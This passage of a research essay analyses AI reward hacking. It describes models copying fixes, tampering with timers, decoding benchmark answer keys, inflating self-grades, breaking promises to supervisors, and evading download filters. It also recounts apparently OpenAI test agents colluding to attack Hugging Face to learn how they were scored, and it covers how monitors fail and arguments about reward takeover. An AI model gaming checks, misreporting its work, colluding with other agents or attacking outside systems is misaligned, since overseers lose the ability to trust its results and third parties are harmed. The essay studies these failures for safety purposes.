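ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports a different result for the same models from another company, Datacurve, which found copied fixes in about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of those by the older Opus 4.6. Cursor's finding that sealing the environment barely changed Opus 4.6's score does not contradict this, because a model that copies only fixes it could have written itself would score the same without access to them.

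Gui's results for Opus 4.8 are harder to reconcile with Cursor's. The only suspicious pattern Gui recorded for the model was a search of installed packages, on a task where such a search was probably ordinary work. But Gui used different tasks and instructions, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to hack. A model's cheating rate in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

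SpecBench shows the opposite trend, in which weaker models do worse. Agents built 30 systems, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. Almost every agent did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models had a larger gap between visible and hidden scores. The gap also grew with code length. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Code length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

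Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare in the programs they examined. A more typical program was a database that could join tables or group rows but failed when a query did both. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had raised its visible score by making individual features work, which is part of the target, so most of the gap is unfinished work that a weak programmer can leave without cheating.

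The two trends are compatible because stronger models may leave less work unfinished and also be better at finding loopholes. But capability alone predicts cheating poorly. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, while their exploit rates on standard tasks were 0% and 11.8% respectively.

Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero succeeded only slightly more often than V3 but exploited loopholes more than 20 times as often. Thaman treats this as strong evidence about the training procedures as a whole, which differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

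### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some of the most advanced models were cheating in its tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a case from that report in which o3 was asked to make a program faster but instead tampered with the function that measured time.

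METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

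| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The same ten attempts can therefore put the model's 50% time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on how cheats are counted.

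Each rule for scoring cheats introduces an error. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task, as Opus 4.8 apparently often could. Counting them as successes confuses programming ability with skill at finding loopholes. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding cheats removes attempts that would probably have failed. Excluding them also left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

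METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark results and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is about the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

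Comparing several benchmarks can at least show that a score is suspicious. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. Its developers suspected a hack because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen as much, and they soon found and fixed the loophole. As in the Volkswagen case, the comparison works only if the other tests do not share the loophole.

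### Closing the loopholes

Removing loopholes makes arbitrage harder. To remove them, Thaman randomised intermediate results, checked each step, protected the scoring files and limited which files the agent could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The same agent found the identifiers by legitimate means once it could no longer access the precomputed ones. The changes targeted loopholes Thaman already knew about, so they may be less effective against new ones.

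New loopholes can appear during training. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that found some. Before training, its developers had removed the links to later versions of each project. As training continued, the agent learned to reconnect to GitHub, the website that hosted the projects, or to download the history by other means. The developers could not turn off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation, so they blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading.

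With this rule in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps during training, and the developers found by inspection that the rule had effectively eliminated hacking. The cost account would predict longer attempts once the quick route is closed, although the developers attribute them to a new ability to handle long tasks. The rule depends on particular words, so an agent might get past it by assembling an address from separate pieces.

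Other leaks do not involve the network. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model found the code it was supposed to write in a folder left over from building the program. Developers cannot delete everything that looks like a clue. *One to More, More to One* keeps the labels of earlier versions because some projects will not build without them.

The Qwen Team later added a monitor that examines everything an agent does, along with a judge that filters out badly designed tasks. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes involving hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the better model was worse.

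The same paper examined which suspicious behaviours correlated with success in an environment that the team had already cleaned. The average success rate was 60.0%. Agents searched the project's history in 21.1% of runs and succeeded in 56.6% of those. They retrieved some form of the solution in only 4.3% of runs, but succeeded in 72.3% of those. After the cleaning, searching the history apparently no longer helped, but retrieving a solution still did. These are correlations, and agents may search the history mainly on tasks they find difficult.

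AI monitors are least reliable where the code is complicated. When Zhong and colleagues tested monitors on known cheats, the monitors caught 86% to 89% on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving compatibility with older software, even though the task was to stop using an outdated setting. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge worked very well in clear cases and that hidden tests added little.

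METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

Changing the tests can also have drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, which narrowed the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but widened it for the C compiler by 25. Extra tests seem to help when an agent can do the work and needs a clearer target, but when it can't do the work, they just give it more tests to fit.

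### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

A model that learns to hack its tests may learn other bad behaviour too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a model information about ways to hack and then trained it in some of Anthropic's own coding environments. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their results. The model learned to hack extensively. In separate tests, it also behaved badly in ways its training had not directly taught. It cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to share its trainers' aims, and the researchers report that it sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases.

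The experiment shows that learning to hack can have these effects, but not how often they arise in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the information about hacking and selected the environments. Later training on human ratings only partly helped. According to notes by a reader, chrisg777, on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, it left a model that misbehaved in some contexts and not in others. A developer who tested only the contexts where the model behaved well would miss the problem.

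The researchers also tested *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour without making the model hack less. The instruction changes what the model learns from using the loophole, perhaps because a model that has permission to hack is no longer practising disobedience. Unlike cleaning the environment, it doesn't make the loophole harder to use. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator thezvi gives a similar explanation and expects the method to work on more capable models, though probably not fully on extremely advanced ones.

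*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides further evidence for both effects. Misbehaviour in its tests increased when models began to hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Models that hacked under an inoculation prompt scored about as well on these tests as models that had never hacked.

The same paper reports an attempt to achieve this without the prompt, by first training a model on invented documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. But learning to hack still made it misbehave more widely, so endorsing the idea was not enough to replace the instruction during training.

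## Models that control their own score

Unlike the coding agents, a system that sets its own score can cheat without first finding a weakness in a test. It is like an employee whose company scraps the wristbands and pays her bonus on whatever step count she reports.

AI researchers say a model is *wireheading* when it takes control of the channel that delivers its reward instead of earning the reward. The name refers to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) call a system that short-circuits its reward signal a "rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law".

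### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure scored each answer's accuracy. For summaries it was ROUGE, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary.

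| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | Accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so if grades rise only in Selfgrade, the cause is the link between grade and reward, not the request for a grade.

Each model trained for 500 rounds. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

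Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models therefore overrated their summaries even when the grade earned them nothing, and linking the grade to the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, inflation was near zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

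Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because their quality is ambiguous. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that lower accuracy leaves more room for inflation. A model with an accuracy of 0.20 can overrate itself by up to 0.80, compared with only 0.20 for a model with an accuracy of 0.80.

In Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but in this condition a correct answer earned no reward by itself. Mistral may have kept an ability it already had, or it may have graded its correct answers higher early in training, which would have rewarded correctness indirectly.

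In an online post of the same title, the researchers distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking. The game correctly counted the points of the boat that circled for bonus items, but the points rewarded the wrong thing, so this was not wireheading. The researchers don't think self-grading is currently a serious problem, since developers usually filter such data before training on it, but they expect more trouble if models learn continuously without supervision.

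### When writing the score beats doing the task

Africa and Ting also prove when controlling the signal is the better strategy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent counts a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its value now. The proof needs three conditions:

1. Some action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1.
2. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1.
3. The manipulating action is available in every state.

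An agent that manipulates at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does one step of honest work and then behaves optimally gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating immediately is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If honest work earns up to 0.8 per step and γ is 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10, and a single honest step reduces that to at most 9.8. The advantage of 0.2 is the same whatever the value of γ, but it disappears if honest work can earn full marks. The third condition is also needed, because an agent that could reach the scoring system only by doing some honest work might do that work first.

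The proof contains no term for effort. The wristband employee's two routes paid the same bonus, so she chose the cheaper one. A self-grading model writes a grade either way, and writing 1 takes no more work than writing 0.6, but it pays more. When payments differ, the switching condition becomes

P(arb) − C(arb) > P(int) − C(int),

and a difference in payment can satisfy it even when the costs are equal. Grade inflation is therefore informational arbitrage without any search for least effort.

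### Tampering as a means to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out a more general theory. It defines *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes gaming a badly chosen reward function. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates its reward or by corrupting the feedback used to train that program. It can also tamper with the function's input, so that a sound program calculates the reward from false information.

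They draw a *causal influence diagram*, the kind of graph that Ward and colleagues applied to the rater's belief. If no path leads from the agent's decisions through the reward program to a later reward, tampering with the program cannot be an *instrumental goal*, or a means to reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

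Everitt and colleagues examine *current-RF optimisation*, a design in which the agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. It can bring one diamond, or rewrite its reward function to count rocks as diamonds and bring three rocks. A robot that maximises observed reward chooses the rewrite, which earns it 3 per step instead of 1. Under current-RF optimisation, the robot scores both plans with its present reward function, so it values the three rocks at −3 per step and brings the diamond.

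Judging possible futures by the robot's current program removes the benefit of rewriting that program, but other problems remain. If the robot could paint the rocks to look like diamonds, the unchanged program would still give it 3 per step, so falsified inputs need a separate remedy. The robot might also resist a correction its designers wanted to make, because a future in which it obeys a different program can score badly under its current one.

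A model can have an incentive to tamper with its score without doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) separates three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Self-grading makes the last two stages easy to reach, because the model has to write a grade at every step and soon learns that high grades are rewarded.

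Tampering that takes initiative appears to be much rarer. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who gave language models opportunities to tamper with their reward. They observed tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, the model also tried to hide it. However, a training process can run millions of trials and reinforce the few in which tampering succeeds.

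### Would an advanced agent take over its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably take control of its own reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number on the box, but the agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees.

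The agent can test which hypothesis is correct by holding a card with "1" on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes to 1, only the hypothesis about the camera fits the result, and the agent can then earn the maximum by keeping the card in place. People might take the card away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that such an agent could become dangerous, because it could always use more resources to make its reward a little more secure.

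Their argument rests on six assumptions, which say roughly that:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when an experiment is worthwhile.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs it little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
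6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption is especially open to dispute, because nobody knows which of two hypotheses a future training process would favour when both fit the same data. Designers might be able to make the fourth false, for example by shutting the agent down after any interference with the camera, provided that they noticed it in time and the agent expected them to. The fifth and sixth extrapolate to systems that nobody has built. A more basic objection is that ordinary training may not produce the kind of agent the argument starts with, one that plans to get as much reward as it can.

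### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

A designer can also try to remove the benefit of tampering without preventing tampering. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, do this by changing which action the supervisor rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query, and learns only from that rating.

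Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the rating received during that step.

| Action taken | Action rated | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent gets ratings only for the action it has just taken. It gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. With independent queries, the button adds 10 to the ratings of both actions equally often. If the agent presses it half the time, the average rating is 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so working stays ahead by 1, as it would without the button.

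The proof follows the same reasoning. Write δ(k) for the true rating of query k, c for the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) for the change in the agent's weights that makes k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into two factors only because the action, which determines c, is independent of the query. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering. Individual updates can still mislead the agent, so the result is about the direction of learning over many steps.

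The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for this to work. In the example, she gives pressing the button a rating of 0 because it is useless, and she may not know that it changes her ratings. A penalty for tampering would fail whenever the agent found a method she could not detect.

Decoupled approval's guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button itself. The button's average rating is then 10 times the probability that the agent presses it, which exceeds the rating of 1 for working once the agent presses it more than a tenth of the time. Tampering that replaces every rating with the same number destroys all the information in the ratings, and no choice of queries can recover it. A model that gives itself full marks for every answer causes the same problem, so decoupled approval would not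 make self-grading safe.

The supervisor must also judge an action's long-term consequences in advance, because the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected approval at each step. In simulated 3D environments built to study tampering, standard agents tampered, while those trained by decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well. The supervisor in those experiments was artificial and rated actions more accurately than a designer can expect people to.

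### Does reward become the model's goal?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, and that this need not produce a system that thinks about reward or values it. A model that has never tampered with its score has never been rewarded for doing so. It may have learned to care about something else, or just to repeat the behaviour that was rewarded. Turner's claim is about what training usually produces, so it allows for some models that pursue reward.

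The self-grading experiment fits this account. The models gave themselves various grades and training reinforced the high ones, so high grades became more common. Like the evolved circuit, which needed no concept of an oscillator, the models needed no concept of reward for this to happen.

An experimenter who wants to test for more than this has to change the model's expectations about which actions earn reward. A fixed habit would continue, but a model that follows cues about what is rewarded would change its behaviour. A model with reward as a goal should also take new steps to get it, even when they require extra effort, such as looking for information about the reward that nobody has supplied.

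In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far models are *reward-seeking*, meaning that they represent their grader, the process that scores their work, and act on their beliefs about what it rewards. The researchers changed these beliefs by training the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Telling a model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because some models suspect a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

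The first attempts failed. Researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. Documents about the grader could cause the same problem, since a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred one style and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy read the reverse. The measure is

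gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

where R is the share of answers that use style f. If the first copy uses it in 90% of answers and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 points in the grader's favour. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents described only what each authority preferred, not what AI models did.

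To check the measure, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. This result suggests the measure is better for comparing versions of a model than for establishing which authority a model favours most.

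### What the grader experiments found

Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The models sided with the grader more as training continued, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the later models were probably not just more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

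Another test had more at stake. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

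The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, of whether the model would falsify reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one later.

Training had a similar effect on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to hack the tests by editing them. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing them cannot explain why the models changed their coding style.

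These results are evidence against the view that reward only instils fixed habits. The late o3 model changed its behaviour in response to new information about the grader, even when this meant going against its developers. But the results don't establish that reward was its ultimate goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and that their measure doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that had learned a general rule of doing what graders like, without any plan to obtain reward, would also score highly. Most of the tests also don't show what a model would give up for approval, since changes such as using different quotation marks require no sacrifice.

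The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measure worked reliably. If the measure showed no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in varied coding environments with loopholes. The models also hacked in new environments with a different structure, but Yudelson and Ivanov describe the learned behaviour as a set of context-dependent strategies rather than a general disposition. The behaviour spread very little, except that the models sought success or reward where it was fairly easy to get. This is compatible with the larger gaps that Højmark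 and colleagues found, because a model can be very sensitive to graders in coding tasks without pursuing reward everywhere.

### Following a displayed payoff

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models on simulated workplace decisions in which a dashboard showed the payoff. The models could see what would raise their score, but could not write the score themselves. They learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, and continued to do so in areas of work they had not been trained on. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models' choices changed to match. Che and Wu call this behaviour "reward-channel addiction".

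*Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), a podcast about the study, describes the design and results. A language model wrote the script, so its figures are less reliable than the paper's. According to the podcast, each action had a payoff, which training rewarded, and a true quality, which training did not reward. In one version, an action's description alone revealed whether its payoff was high. Models in that version pursued high payoffs whether the dashboard was visible, hidden or random, and editing the display had no effect.

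In the other version, only the dashboard showed which action scored highest. That action scored about 14, honest work about 4, and a guess among the other actions less than 3 on average. A model that read the dashboard could therefore score about 10 more than the best it could do without it. Models trained with a visible dashboard took the action it showed in 97% to 100% of new cases. With the dashboard hidden, the rate fell to about 10%.

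The contrast between the two versions fits Turner's account well. Models learned to read the dashboard in the version where reading it increased their reward. In the other version, reading it brought no extra reward, so training would not have reinforced it.

Che and Wu then tested the models on safety decisions, which their training had not included. When the dashboard showed a payoff for an unsafe action, the trained models abandoned the safe action they otherwise always took. According to the podcast, they chose unsafe actions 100% of the time with the display and 0% without it. In a further test, the safe action kept its normal payoff, but the display showed about three times as much for an unsafe one. Models with the money training ended up choosing the unsafe action in all three runs when this offer was visible and in none when it was hidden. A model without that training chose it in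 one of three runs when the offer was visible.

The most striking percentages come from an artificial form of training that scores every option, including those the model did not choose. When models learned only from their own choices, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, they followed the display in about 77% to 83% of new cases outside safety. One model showed no effect until the researchers changed a training setting. The study tested only single choices from a menu, so it does not show how such a model would behave over a long task.

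The models stopped making unsafe choices when the dashboard was hidden and resumed as soon as it was shown again, so they had kept what they learned and needed only the dashboard to act on it. This looks like a flexible habit of finding and taking the option that looks best on a display, which carries over to new areas because their displays look alike. The habit is more than repetition of particular actions, but it need not involve a goal. A model that wanted the payoff would presumably look for the dashboard when it was missing, but these models had no opportunity to do so. A better test would hide the dashboard and let the model give up part of its payoff to see it.

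## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The models that followed a displayed payoff had no chance to search for it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent days trying to find out how OpenAI scored their work. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely in the hope of learning more about the scoring. This much work is hard to explain if arbitrage is a search for least effort.

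OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI's is a technical report. METR's, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their text.

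### From the first message to the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible, because the named weakness does not let anyone in. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

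During training in May, agents had already begun leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied software. By early July they were using it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that this took them less than four hours.

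Over the next two days, hundreds of agents looked for a way to make the scorer accept such a flag. Some gained access to Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, and by that afternoon most of the agents exchanging messages had joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of them stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later.

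About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why they went on after finding the flags

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit the named weaknesses. That ability is the target, and the proxy signal is a pass from the automatic scorer. An agent is meant to obtain the flag by exploiting the weakness, then use the flag to earn the pass. If it calculates the flag instead, it can pass without exploiting the weakness. On an impossible task, any pass must come from a bypass, as in ImpossibleBench.

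According to METR, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the named weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make a calculated flag look legitimate by altering the target software, the records or the scorer. Many hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about how the scorer worked.

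To study motives, METR took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI system label the reasons in their chains of thought. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
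| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system judged that the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because METR's team had no time to inspect the labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the incident. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

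OpenAI's report and early coverage such as Fortune (2026) describe the agents as looking for solutions. METR's conclusion is more convincing, even without the percentages, because the agents could already calculate their flags and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. A record of another successful attempt might still have shown them what the scorer accepted, which helps explain why the motives overlap.

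The agents' false belief also complicates the test of least effort. They had two easier options, giving up or submitting the calculated flag and hoping, but they did not expect either to work as well.

The agents would have risked little by submitting the calculated flag. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* summarises a Fortune article of 16 October 2026 about a scoring analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. An agent minimising effort would therefore have submitted the flag immediately.

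An agent that wanted the best chance of passing might keep working. Suppose a pass is worth 1, an agent with an impossible task gives the calculated flag a 10% chance of passing, and three more days of work would raise this to 15%. Submitting now is worth 0.10. Continuing is worth 0.15 minus whatever the agent deducts for three days of computation, so continuing is better if the deduction is below 0.05.

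In this example, as with Volkswagen, a moderate penalty for failed cheating can make concealment more attractive. If computation is free and the penalty is 0.15, submitting now is worth 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.15, or about −0.04, while working for three days first is worth 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.02, so the penalty deters only the quick cheat. It has to exceed about 0.18 before admitting failure is better than both.

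### A costly route can still be arbitrage

The test for arbitrage holds the target fixed and doesn't measure effort, so a route that bypasses the target can still take a lot of work. On an impossible task, comparing the effort each route takes would not be enough to predict which one an agent chooses. The honest route cannot pass, so the agent may put a lot of effort into another route that has only a small chance of passing.

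Effort may still influence the order in which agents try things, even if they end up taking a very difficult route. Within hours, the ExploitGym agents found a way to calculate flags, and they turned to Hugging Face only after two days of other attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar pattern in several cases, with agents often escalating when a developer closes an easier way to cheat.

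Rogero also describes a smaller case, which Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. In some runs it identified the benchmark, then looked online for the answers and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. BrowseComp uses agreement with its answer key as a proxy for research skill, so decoding the key let the model answer correctly without doing the research.

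This route worked in one of nine documented attempts. If every attempt took the same effort, each success took nine attempts' worth of effort, which makes the route a poor way to save work. It could still make sense for a model that had run out of honest leads, or for one whose choices did not depend on effort.

### Impossible tasks

The agents may have cheated so laboriously because honest work was even harder. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of this difference may arise because an agent with an easy task can finish before it discovers the messages.

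The creators estimate that at least 30% of the 898 tasks, or about 270, are impossible, yet models had produced correct answers to all but 198. Either the estimate is too high or models had already passed some impossible tasks by unintended routes.

The task's impossibility explains why agents started looking for another route better than why they kept going, since they could have stopped and reported the problem. They also seem to have been influenced by other agents. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

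This explanation would look weak if agents with solvable tasks joined just as often when given the same amount of time. Another test would be to give agents an acceptable alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues greatly reduced o3's cheating on impossible coding tasks by letting it ask for human help. If ExploitGym agents had a similar option and still attacked other systems, having impossible tasks would explain much less of their behaviour.

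### Computation without a price

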